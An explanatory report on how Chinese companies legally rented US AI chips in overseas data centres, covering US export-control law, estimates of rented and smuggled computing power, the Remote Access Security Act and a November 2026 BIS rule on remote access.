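# Chinese firms' remote access to US AI chips and the dispute over export controls

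## Why could Chinese firms legally rent chips they could not buy?

In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was training AI systems over the internet on about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. INF Tech could not have bought those chips without a US licence, but *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes such rentals as "perfectly legal" under US law at the time.

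Export controls require a government licence to send certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls on products with both civilian and military uses. Its rulebook, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), sets out which items need a licence, and for which destinations, users and uses. On 7 October 2022, BIS imposed a licence requirement on exports to China of advanced AI chips and computers containing them. It revised the controls a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Since 17 November 2023, exporters have also needed a licence to supply such chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries.

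BIS can approve some exports that require a licence. Under a January 2026 rule, for example, it reviews applications to send certain advanced chips to China case by case (BIS, 2026). But the licence requirement applies only when somebody ships an item or passes it to a new user. Remote access, which means using a chip over a network from another location, does not obviously involve either. Critics call this gap the cloud loophole.

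### What the law counts as an export

BIS draws its authority from the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) of 2018. The act covers three kinds of event, and the U.S. Code's chapter *Export Control Reform* defines them as follows:

- An **export** is the shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States in any manner, or the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States.
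- A **reexport** is the shipment or transmission of an item from one foreign country to another, or the release of technology or source code to a foreign person outside the United States.
- An **in-country transfer** is a change in the end use or end user of an item within the same foreign country.

The definition of an "item" lists commodities, software and technology, but not computing power. "Technology" means information necessary to develop, produce or use an item.

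In the Indonesian case, delivering the chips to the data centre is an export or a reexport, which BIS can control. When an engineer in Shanghai then logs in, they send data to Indonesia and receive results back, but no chip crosses a border.

The wording left BIS some room to take a broader view. The statute's definition of export begins with "includes", which suggests that other acts might qualify. BIS's own definition, in *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), begins with "means" and gives a closed list. Under one entry, a person in the United States who transfers the registration, control or ownership of certain spacecraft to a foreigner has exported them, wherever they are, so an export need not involve movement. BIS wrote no similar entry for chips. One could also argue that a data centre changes the end user of its chips when it takes on a Chinese tenant, which would make the rental an in-country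 transfer. But in a series of published letters, BIS had treated the tenant as the customer of a service.

### The advisory opinions

An advisory opinion is a letter in which BIS tells a company how the EAR apply to facts the company describes. The most important one for remote access dates from 13 January 2009, long before anyone rented chips to train large AI models. A company had asked whether the EAR covered "grid and cloud computing". BIS (2009) replied that they did not, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

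Because the service lay outside the EAR, the provider had no duty to ask about a customer's nationality. The provider also was not the exporter of whatever the customer computed. BIS reasoned that an exporter is the party in the United States that controls sending an item and has a primary interest in the transaction, but it was the user who benefited from sending the results abroad. The foreign user could not be the exporter either, because the definition requires a person in the United States.

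BIS also named exceptions. Non-public software and unpublished manuals or technical instructions could themselves be exports if the provider sent them to the customer. A separate provision requires US persons to get a licence for any service they know will directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere, even if no controlled item is involved. Knowing includes being aware of a high probability that the service will do so. Training a commercial language model did not fall under this provision.

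The January 2011 opinion, sometimes cited for the same proposition, dealt with a narrower matter. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that it concerned a cloud provider's foreign IT staff, who might see customers' controlled data. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States normally counts as a "deemed export", but BIS concluded that the provider needed no licence for its staff because it was not the exporter of its customers' data. The opinion therefore built on the one from 2009 and did not reconsider whether computing capacity is an export. In the view of Nixon Peabody's *Export Controls Alert* (2011), the two letters covered few scenarios and left cloud users responsible for compliance.

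In November 2014 BIS extended the reasoning to software. A company wanted to let customers run applications on its servers without downloading them. In its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), BIS found no export of software, because the foreign user sends data to a US server and receives processed data back. It added that an export of technology might still occur. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* pointed out how literal this approach is, since the foreign customer uses the program just as if it were on a local hard drive. Similarly, for most AI training, it makes little difference to a customer renting a chip whether the chip is nearby or in another country.

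It is unclear how far these letters protect today's rentals. Each one applies to the facts in the request, and BIS warned in 2009 that different facts could bring different obligations. The 2009 case involved a shifting pool of machines and a provider that could not see what its customers were running. A Chinese company that reserves thousands of identifiable chips, sometimes under contracts that Tan puts at five to seven years, is in a different position. But the central argument, that nothing is shipped to the user, applies equally to both, so law firms continued to treat rentals as generally permitted. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) gave that advice in July, with reminders about technology exports, sanctions and the limits on US persons.

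In November 2026 BIS took a less permissive position in a new rule on remote access. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule contains "contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese companies. But the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) states that US export controls did not bar this kind of remote access before the rule. Wiley's reading is more natural given what BIS had published since 2009, though a particular deal could still have broken some other provision.

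### Renting abroad and renting inside the United States

The location of the data centre makes a considerable difference to what BIS can do about a rental.

When chips are shipped to a data centre in a third country such as Indonesia or Malaysia, BIS can attach conditions to the shipment, for example that the operator must not serve certain customers. The 2009 opinion contains a precedent. License Exception APP, a standing permission, allowed computers to be shipped abroad on the condition that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not use them, in person or "computationally". BIS confirmed that this condition could bind a cloud provider, but waived it where a provider pooled many machines and could not tell which one a user was on.

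BIS made little use of this power over AI chips in foreign data centres. Tan suggests that officials did not yet see remote access as an imminent threat. BIS could also attach conditions only where a licence was required, and shipments to several of the countries that host these data centres did not need one if the buyer was not Chinese. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, would have created a worldwide licence requirement, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Where a licence was required, BIS did sometimes address remote use. Its January 2026 rule on chip sales to China requires applicants to list remote end users in China and several other countries, and requires the recipient of the chips to screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

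A data centre inside the United States gives BIS no such opportunity. A sale from an American supplier to an American operator, or to a foreign company's US subsidiary, is not an export. If a customer in China then rents the chips, the chips still have not left the United States. Tan thinks that Chinese firms probably do rent inside the United States, but there is little evidence, and he suspects that they prefer third countries because Washington can collect intelligence more easily at home. This is where BIS most clearly lacks authority. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, would grant that authority by adding remote access to the events that BIS may control.

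### Smuggling, and the units of measurement

Renting is often discussed together with smuggling, which is physically moving chips into China in violation of the controls. Comparing the two requires a common measure, because the computing power of 1,000 chips can vary widely by model.

Analysts usually convert chip counts to H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, bases the conversion on 8-bit operations per second. Its figures imply that one B200, a Blackwell chip, counts as about 2.5 H100s. A batch of 50,000 chips, 80% B200s and 20% H100s, would therefore count as about 110,000 H100-equivalents (40,000 × 2.5 + 10,000 × 1).

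US export rules use a different measure, total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or roughly 15,800. The November 2026 rule applies to data centres that provide Chinese customers with more than 12 million TPP, or the equivalent of about 760 H100s.

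Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, which would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China. It drew on indictments and press investigations of chips that went missing from legitimate supply chains, and on reporting about dealers who sell banned chips within China. Publicly alleged cases alone add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, though courts have not yet tested most of them. The range is wide largely because Epoch AI had to guess how much smuggling goes undetected. Its central assumption is that about a quarter comes to light, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud.

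The estimate leaves out chips that Chinese customers use in data centres abroad, so it does not measure renting. A rental total would have to be added to it.

### Purchases through foreign subsidiaries

A Chinese company can also set up a subsidiary in Malaysia, for example, to buy chips and use them there. As with renting, the chips never enter China, but the Chinese group owns them. Since November 2023 such a purchase has required a licence. The requirement applies if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5), which includes China.

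In 2025 it became unclear whether the test was still in force. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026) explains that the AI Diffusion Rule had moved the requirement from one section of the EAR to another. When BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, exporters had reason to wonder whether the older requirement had lapsed too. On 29 May 2026, an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began to circulate in Washington. It alleged that Chinese companies could now obtain the most advanced chips without restriction.

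BIS responded on 31 May with *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). It wrote that the license requirement still applied everywhere outside the United States, because the May 2025 decision covered only what the Diffusion Rule had added. In June, BIS added in *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) that the requirement covered servers and other products containing the chips.

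Officials disagreed about whether this closed a gap or restated the law. Quartz (2026) quotes a BIS spokesperson as saying the requirements had been "in place since 2023". Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), relying on Bloomberg's reporting, describes an argument within the administration over whether its policy had left a gap, and whether companies had used that gap to ship Blackwell chips to Chinese-linked firms in Malaysia and Singapore.

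BIS has the better case on the wording, because its May 2025 announcement concerned new requirements and the headquarters test was not new. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reads the guidance the same way. Even so, some sellers may well have acted for a year as though the test had lapsed. BIS told bona fide data centre operators that, "until further notice", the guidance did not require them to stop using their chips. Hogan Lovells takes this to cover chips that arrived without a valid licence, which suggests that BIS thought there might be some.

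The guidance did not affect renting. In the summer of 2026, a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary needed a licence to buy a cluster of Blackwell chips, but it could generally rent an identical cluster from an unrelated operator without a licence.

### Two meanings of "evade"

Chinese firms that rented US AI chips mostly complied with export controls, though they may have defeated the controls' purpose. Smuggling chips both breaks the controls and defeats their purpose. Accounts of this subject often describe Chinese firms as "evading" the controls, which can mean either breaking them or defeating their purpose while complying. BIS did not make this distinction when it announced the November 2026 rule. It wrote of ensuring that restrictions "cannot be circumvented" through remote computing (BIS 2026), although its own letters had placed remote computing outside those restrictions.

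Showing that a company broke the rules takes different evidence from showing that renting defeated the purpose of the controls. To show a violation, an investigator has to establish who owned the chips, where they went, whether a licence was necessary, and what the seller knew. Morrison Foerster describes the purpose of the controls as limiting the ability of Chinese companies to obtain the computing power for frontier AI. Whether renting defeated that purpose depends on how much computing power Chinese firms rented, what they did with it, and how well they could have managed with the chips available at home.

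## How much computing power do Chinese firms rent, and what does it give them?

Nobody has published a reliable figure for how much computing power Chinese firms rent, because cloud providers do not disclose what share of their capacity Chinese customers use. Most of what is publicly known comes from journalists who obtained contracts or internal records, and from analysts who add up what the journalists found.

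### The reported deals

INF Tech's rental of about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia is one of the smaller deals. In December 2025 Tencent, the owner of WeChat, agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200 chips, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a US think tank. The provider was Datasection, according to *Remote Access Security Act*, a blog post by the company Introl.

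Alibaba's deals with Megaspeed are larger, and more detail about them is public. Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company that the United States has blacklisted over the risk that it could divert Nvidia chips to China. Reuters reviewed internal records of about $13.3 billion in contracts, deposits, loans and other transactions from 2024 and 2025, some of them overlapping. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) lists several with an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore:

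- two amendments from March 2025 to an agreement running until March 2028, with refundable deposits of $2.12 billion for 615 "computing modules" and $1.52 billion for 440 systems with Blackwell chips
- a $445 million agreement for 2,248 computing modules
- an arrangement worth about $340 million for 625 systems in Indonesia
- a $1.1 billion supplement for another 44,820 petaflops of computing capacity, due by the end of February 2026.

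Megaspeed's purchases help convert these entries into chip counts. In July 2025 its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, ordered 249 modules of GB300 chips, a Blackwell model, for $804 million. That is about $3.2 million per module, roughly the price of a rack of 72 chips. Such a rack delivers about 180 petaflops in 16-bit arithmetic, and 249 × 180 is exactly 44,820. The $1.1 billion supplement therefore probably covers those 249 racks, or about 17,900 chips. The 2,248 modules match a Speedmatrix order for 2,248 servers with H200 chips, which would contain about 18,000 chips at the normal eight per server.

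The March 2025 deposits come to about $3.45 million per system, so those systems are probably racks too. If the two amendments do not overlap, they cover 1,055 racks and about 76,000 chips. Because the deposits are about as large as the price of the hardware, a customer that pays them and then uses the machines for three years is in much the same position as a buyer, although Alibaba's contracts are for computing services.

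Reuters could not establish which of the transactions went ahead, who used all the equipment, or whether anyone obtained the US licences that some of the deals may have needed. At least some chips seem to have reached Alibaba. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan Ai Leng, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. The Malaysian group YTL owns the site and says it complies with Malaysian law and US trade controls (SoyaCincau, *YTL Power denies helping China obtain Nvidia GPUs*, 2026). Its statement does not contradict the New York Times report, since such hosting was generally legal.

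Less detail is available about ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. According to Asia Times, the Financial Times reported in November 2025 that ByteDance and Alibaba were training models in South-East Asian data centres. TechSpot says the offshore clusters typically use chips from the H100 and A100 families. ByteDance also has a large cluster with Oracle in Johor, but estimates of its size vary widely. Such rentals are not new. Carnegie counts at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities that have sought restricted US technology through clouds in third countries, and in January 2025 the chip analyst Dylan Patel told ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that ByteDance was a top customer at Oracle and Google.

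Companies with partial Chinese ownership or Chinese customers built at least 29 of the 85 large data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, according to a New York Times count reported by Faisal (2026) in *US Money and Nvidia Chips Built China's AI Hub in Southeast Asia*. The count is of buildings, not chips, and it may include all the sites of a company with only one Chinese customer. The economist Garcia Herrero (2026) makes the stronger claim, in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, that Chinese firms dominate the region's rental market. Both could be right, because not every large data centre rents out AI chips.

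### Estimating the total

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, sets an upper and a lower bound. The upper bound starts with all advanced AI chips and removes those that Chinese customers could not be renting:

1. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon chips sold from 2022 to the end of 2025 add up to about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's data.
2. Without the chips that went to China or to companies that offer no cloud services, about 16 million remain. Google, Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and a mixed group of other buyers hold them.
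3. Without the computing power that leading US AI labs use, about 11 million remain. King includes labs' data centres that opened as late as May 2026, since operators need three to six months to test new chips.
4. A closer look at the mixed group of other buyers brings the total down to about 9 million.

The nine million estimate covers what providers could rent to anyone in the world, so it is little help in working out how much Chinese firms actually rent. Even as a ceiling, it may be too high, because the largest cloud companies use many of their chips themselves, and Epoch AI finds it "quite unclear" how their own use compares with what they rent out. This uncertainty matters a great deal in the case of Google, whose own TPU chips account for almost 4 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*.

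King adds up the rentals described in press reports and company statements to get a lower bound of 670,000 H100-equivalents. She thinks the true figure is probably close to this if the reports are accurate. It could still be lower, because some reported deals are for capacity that providers had not yet delivered, and the Megaspeed records show that delivery can be hard to confirm.

King writes that even a modest amount of renting could be raising China's computing power "by over 60%". If that refers to the 670,000 rented H100-equivalents, China's existing stock would be about 1.1 million (670,000 ÷ 0.6). Epoch AI's smuggling study implies a similar total of about 1.2 million for chips that China bought legally or made itself, so King seems to have left out smuggled chips. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would bring the stock to almost 1.9 million, and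 renting would then add about 36%.

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, tried to count everything. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, by Aqib Zakaria, adds up four sources of computing power:

| Source | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 |
| Made in China | 904,000 |
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 |
| **Total** | **about 2.8 million** |

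To estimate the rented part, Zakaria assigned a range of possible sizes to each known cluster. He added ranges for data centres in the United States, Europe and elsewhere in Asia, and a multiplier for undiscovered rentals. A computer then drew values from these ranges many times. The results ran from 600,000 to 1.8 million, and the ByteDance–Oracle cluster contributed the most uncertainty. On these figures, renting adds 56% to the chips China has at home.

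Zakaria's colleague Nick Corvino also arrived at 2.8 million H100-equivalents in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, by estimating how much computing power China's AI services need. He estimated that running AI models for users, known as inference, takes 237,000 H100-equivalents working continuously. He assumed that chips in service are busy 55% of the time, so inference requires about 431,000. Training clusters add 128,000, for a total of about 558,000. He then assumed that only 20% of all the chips China has ever bought are at work at any moment, since others are in transit, in reserve or waiting for a new training run. Dividing 558,000 by 20% gives 2.8 million.

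The agreement between the two totals is weaker evidence than it looks. Corvino's result depends heavily on the 20% figure. At 10% the result would be 5.6 million, and at 30% it would be 1.9 million. He also seems to count some idle time twice, because the 558,000 already allows for chips that are not busy. Dividing only the computing power in constant use, about 270,000 including training, by 20% gives a result closer to 1.4 million. The two totals may also measure different things. Zakaria's includes rented and smuggled chips. Corvino's counts work done on any chip, but his last step treats the result as a stock of chips that China owns. If it is, the comparable figure from Zakaria would be 1.8 million, which excludes rented chips.

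### Why the numbers are so uncertain

Zakaria asked all four major American cloud providers what percentage of their computing power served Chinese companies, and none would tell him. He considers neoclouds, smaller companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, the least understood part of the market. He had heard many stories of Chinese customers asking them for capacity, but did not know how many of these companies had agreed.

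Customers also rent chips indirectly. The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips* describes documents, seen by Bloomberg, on how Alibaba gets access to chips in Malaysia. Alibaba deals with Megaspeed through a Singaporean shell company, which belongs to a Cayman Islands entity that Alibaba ultimately owns. A search of contracts for Alibaba's name could easily miss such a deal.

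The US government also seems to have lacked complete information. In mid-2026 the enforcement arm of BIS began reviewing how Chinese AI firms gain access to Nvidia hardware overseas, according to The Next Web. Officials were drawing up one list of countries with black markets through which chips reach China, and another of countries hosting chips that Chinese firms use remotely. The second list was unusual for an enforcement office because remote access was legal. The review began a few days after a White House official accused the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI of obtaining restricted chips.

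### What the access is worth

Rented chips are most useful to Chinese firms for training large models, because domestic chips can already do much of the other work. Huxiu's *没有英伟达，大模型也能跑？* ("Can large models run without Nvidia?", 2026) reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu runs models on a cluster of 100,000 domestic chips. Meituan has trained a large model, LongCat-2.0, entirely on domestic hardware.

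But domestic chips are less efficient. Developers usually train a model on a very large body of text, then fine-tune it with further, usually much shorter, training. During fine-tuning, according to Huxiu, Huawei's Ascend 910C achieves 30–35% of its theoretical speed on models with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), while an H100 achieves 40–50%. The H100's theoretical speed is also about 1.3 times the Ascend's, by ChinaTalk's figures. A developer therefore needs roughly 1.7 Ascend chips to replace one H100, and over four to replace a Blackwell chip, if the Blackwell is about as efficient as the H100.

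Whether rented chips are suitable for large training runs is disputed. Zakaria writes that Chinese firms probably cannot use them for large-scale training because of latency, the delay in sending data over long distances. A reader commented below the article that distance from China should not be a barrier, which seems right. During training, the chips mainly exchange data with each other inside the data centre, and engineers in China only have to supply the data at the start and collect the model at the end. Latency is a more serious problem if a company tries to combine chips from several distant sites in one training run, which means that many small rentals are not equivalent to one large one.

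Moving the data can still be awkward. In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data and planned to take the finished models home, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2025). Asia Times reports that they rented about 300 Nvidia servers there. The reader who replied to Zakaria thought Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad were a bigger obstacle than latency. If so, the restrictions would mainly affect fine-tuning on Chinese customers' data, which a company could do in China on fewer chips.

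Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. It expects that interval to grow to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to unnamed people cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). In July, Chen's *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (2026) reported that the company was seeking more Blackwell chips for its next model, which would be much larger than Kimi K3.

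This forecast is for a single company that is unusually exposed. Faisal (2026) notes in *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* that Moonshot rents the computing power it uses for training and prioritizes overseas providers. Alibaba and Tencent have more resources of their own, though Tencent's president, Martin Lau, also told investors that the new restrictions would slow Chinese companies' next models.

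The effect of restricting chips is also hard to separate from the effects of other US measures. Zhipu missed its November target for its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. One of The Business Times' sources partly blamed the delay on safeguards against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. The same source said the computing restrictions could push the release into 2027.

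Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said that Moonshot "acquired GB300-equipped servers" and had used GB300s in Thailand, probably for training. He said this broke US export rules, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (*ChinaTechNews*, 2026). An unlicensed purchase would break those rules, but renting the chips in Thailand generally would not. If Moonshot both bought and rented chips, K3's success does not show how much renting helped.

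### Are single rentals too small to matter?

A few thousand chips is a small number compared with the millions that US companies own. The table below compares the reported rentals with two larger quantities, counting each Blackwell chip as 2.5 H100-equivalents. The Alibaba figures depend on the rack sizes inferred above, and Megaspeed may not have delivered all of the chips.

| | H100-equivalents |
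|---|---|
| INF Tech in Indonesia | about 6,000 |
| Tencent's deal with the Japanese provider | about 37,500 |
| Alibaba's $1.1 billion supplement with Megaspeed | about 45,000 |
| Alibaba's March 2025 amendments with Megaspeed | up to 190,000 |
| All training clusters that China needs, according to ChinaTalk | 128,000 |
| Computing power of leading US labs, implied by King | about 5 million |

Even Alibaba's largest deal amounts to only about 4% of the US labs' computing power, and Tencent's amounts to less than 1%. Renting on this scale would not let a Chinese company match its American competitors' total resources.

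But a company can train a capable model with far less. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.788 million hours on H800 chips, which are about as fast as H100s. At the same efficiency, INF Tech's cluster could repeat that run in about three weeks, and Tencent's in about three days. These figures leave out experiments and failed runs, which can use much more computing power than the final one. Newer models are also larger. GLM-5.5 has roughly 3 trillion parameters, over four times as many as V3.

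Running at 80% of capacity all year, Tencent's 15,000 chips would provide about 263 million H100-hours. That is also substantial compared with ChinaTalk's estimate for all AI training in China, about 298 million H100-hours a year. ChinaTalk's estimate is probably too low, since Chinese companies would have little reason to rent so much more computing power than they need. Even if the true figure were five times as high, this one contract could cover more than a sixth of it.

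The objection is therefore reasonable for the smallest rentals, which mainly help with fine-tuning, experiments and moderately sized models, but not for the largest. If Megaspeed fulfilled its reported agreements with Alibaba, that one company would have gained access to more advanced computing power than many analysts estimate smugglers brought into China in all of 2024.

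## What would the Remote Access Security Act change, and what has the November 2026 rule changed?

The Remote Access Security Act (RASA) would let BIS require a licence for remote access itself. The House of Representatives has passed versions of it twice since 2024, but it was not yet law in early December 2026. In November 2026, BIS used its existing powers to issue a rule that requires a licence to supply chips to a foreign data centre if Chinese companies will use a large amount of computing power there.

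### The bill's progress through Congress

Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the first version of the Remote Access Security Act with one other Republican and two Democrats, according to WTTL Online, a trade newsletter. Bill Sponsor, a website that tracks legislation, dates the first text to 29 April 2024. The House passed the bill by voice vote on 9 September 2024. Akin Gump's *Remote Access Bill Passes House* (2024) describes it as part of a package of legislation on China. The Senate received *H.R. 8152* (2024) the next day and referred it to the Banking Committee. The bill went no further and lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

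Lawler tried again in April 2025 with H.R. 2683. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 51–0, and the full House passed it 369–22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby, another legislative tracker. Dave McCormick, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, had introduced a Senate version, S. 3519, on 17 December 2025. In June 2026 both bills were still with the Senate Banking Committee.

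The most likely route into law is now the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott agreed on 3 December 2026 to attach three export control bills to it. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Faisal writes that the Act also covers remote access to chips in overseas data centres, in language that McCormick backs. On 5 December, Senator Jim Banks, the Overwatch Act's sponsor, said McCormick's export control legislation was "baked into that bill as well" (IANS, *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now*, 2026).

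Neither report makes clear whether the defence bill will contain S. 3519 as McCormick introduced it, the House text or a compromise. The Senate and House texts would give BIS very different powers.

### What the two texts cover

| | House: H.R. 2683 | Senate: S. 3519 |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, including those companies' foreign subsidiaries |
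| Customer's location | Anywhere except where the item is | Outside the United States, and not where the item is |
| Items | Any item under the ECRA's jurisdiction | Items on the Commerce Control List |
| Services | Any network connection | Infrastructure as a service only |
| Required risk | Use "could pose a serious risk" | Use "has demonstrated a serious risk" |
| Knowledge | "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent" | Not specified |
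| Duration | No end date | 10 years |

The Commerce Control List is BIS's list of items with specific technical controls, including advanced AI chips. The House text covers far more items, because many ordinary products fall under the EAR without being on the list.

It also covers far more customers. For example, BIS could use it to control a French company's access to chips in Ireland if the Secretary of Commerce found a serious risk. The Senate text would not allow that, but its definition includes any entity located in one of the four countries, such as the Shanghai subsidiary of an American company.

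Some supporters of the House bill may have had the narrower version in mind. In the debate before the vote, Representative Michael Baumgartner told members that the bill defined remote access as access by "foreign persons of concern" from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, according to the Congressional Record. That definition is in the Senate bill, not the text before the House. Parts of his speech closely match a press release from the previous month, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, 2025).

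The two standards of risk could also lead to different results. Under the House text, the Secretary could act on a risk that has not yet appeared. The Senate bill's phrase "has demonstrated" suggests that the Secretary would need some evidence that the risk already exists. The bill's examples of risk include training a model that makes it substantially easier to build weapons of mass destruction, or one that evades human control through deception. The list is not exhaustive, but a Chinese company training an ordinary commercial chatbot would not clearly fit it.

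The House bill's wording on knowledge is harder to interpret. Grammatically, "negligent" describes the foreign customer's access, but the drafters probably meant to cover providers that fail to check who their customers are. Under the bill, this wording does not lower the level of intent that prosecutors must prove in a criminal case, so a careless provider would mainly risk civil penalties. A provider that checked carefully but was still deceived by a customer might have a defence, because it had not been negligent.

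### Why passing the bill would not restrict anything by itself

Under RASA, a provider would need a licence only after two steps. The Secretary would first have to determine that the use of a particular item posed, or had demonstrated, a serious risk. BIS would then have to write a rule specifying which chips, customers and quantities the requirement covered. RASA does not list prohibited customers or limit how much computing power they may rent, and BIS could still approve individual applications.

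Representative Bill Huizenga's description of the bill as giving administrations "authority and flexibility" is more accurate than Representative Gabe Amo's statement to the House that it "demands that the administration act". Neither text sets a deadline for the determination or the rule, so an administration that preferred to let Chinese firms rent US AI chips could leave the power unused.

Both bills require the Secretary to keep Congress informed about planned rules. The House text specifies that congressional committees do not have to approve them. The Senate text also calls for a public report within a year on matters such as compliance costs, privacy and the speed of licensing decisions.

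### Which cloud services, and whether AI models are included

The Senate bill borrows its definition of infrastructure as a service from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which divides cloud computing into three types:

- With **infrastructure as a service (IaaS)**, the customer rents processors and storage and installs its own software.
- With **platform as a service (PaaS)**, the customer runs its own applications on a system that the provider manages.
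- With **software as a service (SaaS)**, the customer uses the provider's finished application, such as a chatbot.

A Chinese company can train a model in either of the first two ways. The Senate bill applies if the company rents bare servers, but may not apply if it uploads its data to a managed training service on the same chips. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, therefore recommends in its paper *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate add PaaS to the bill. This seems sensible, since a provider could otherwise escape the requirement by putting a management layer on top of its servers.

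Including SaaS would have much wider consequences, because it is how most people use AI models. A person who asks a US chatbot a question is using the model, and the chips it runs on, over a network. The House text has no exception for such use, so if the Secretary found a serious risk, BIS could require licences for foreigners to use American AI models.

The government has already tried to control access to models by other means. IAPS describes a letter in which the Secretary of Commerce told Anthropic, a US AI developer, that it needed a licence to export its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to foreign nationals anywhere in the world. The letter referred to sending or taking the models out of the United States, but it was unclear whether that included letting people use them online, since users do not receive the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anthropic shut off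 access through its applications, which suggests that it read the letter broadly. IAPS doubts whether BIS's current powers support that reading, though the House version of RASA would largely remove the doubt.

Under the Senate version, BIS would have difficulty controlling access to models, even for Chinese users, because using a chatbot is not IaaS. BIS also removed the Biden administration's entry for the weights of advanced AI models from the Commerce Control List in November 2026. But the chips that run the models are still on the list, so BIS could try to control the models through the chips if Congress added SaaS to the bill.

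Adding PaaS could have a similar effect. IAPS's proposed wording covers managed services that let a customer "develop, train, fine-tune, or operate" an AI model. A developer that lets customers build products on its hosted model arguably lets them operate it. If Congress wants to cover training but not everyday use of American models, it would probably need to define "operate" or leave the word out.

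### From the AI Diffusion Rule to the November 2026 rule

The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published on 15 January 2025, would have set different rules for different groups of countries and controlled the weights of some AI models. It would have required licences for shipments of chips to data centres almost anywhere, and BIS could have attached conditions to those licences on who used the chips remotely. The Trump administration decided in May 2025 not to enforce the rule, after protests from industry and allied governments.

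BIS had not replaced it by the time the House voted on RASA in January 2026. Amo, a Democrat, said during the debate that there were "no clear or consistent safeguards" against remote access by adversaries. BIS published the replacement, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), on 19 November 2026. As an interim final rule, it took effect at once, but the public can comment until 19 January 2027. BIS credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing it.

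The November 2026 rule formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept some related provisions, including the worldwide reach of its controls over foreign-made chips that depend on US technology. The rule also makes it harder for chip designers in certain countries to have advanced chips made abroad, which is separate from renting chips.

### How the rule controls renting

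Under the November 2026 rule, anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies covered by the existing headquarters test, such as Chinese companies and their foreign subsidiaries. "Significant" means more than 12 million TPP. The rule does not require a licence to rent out computing power.

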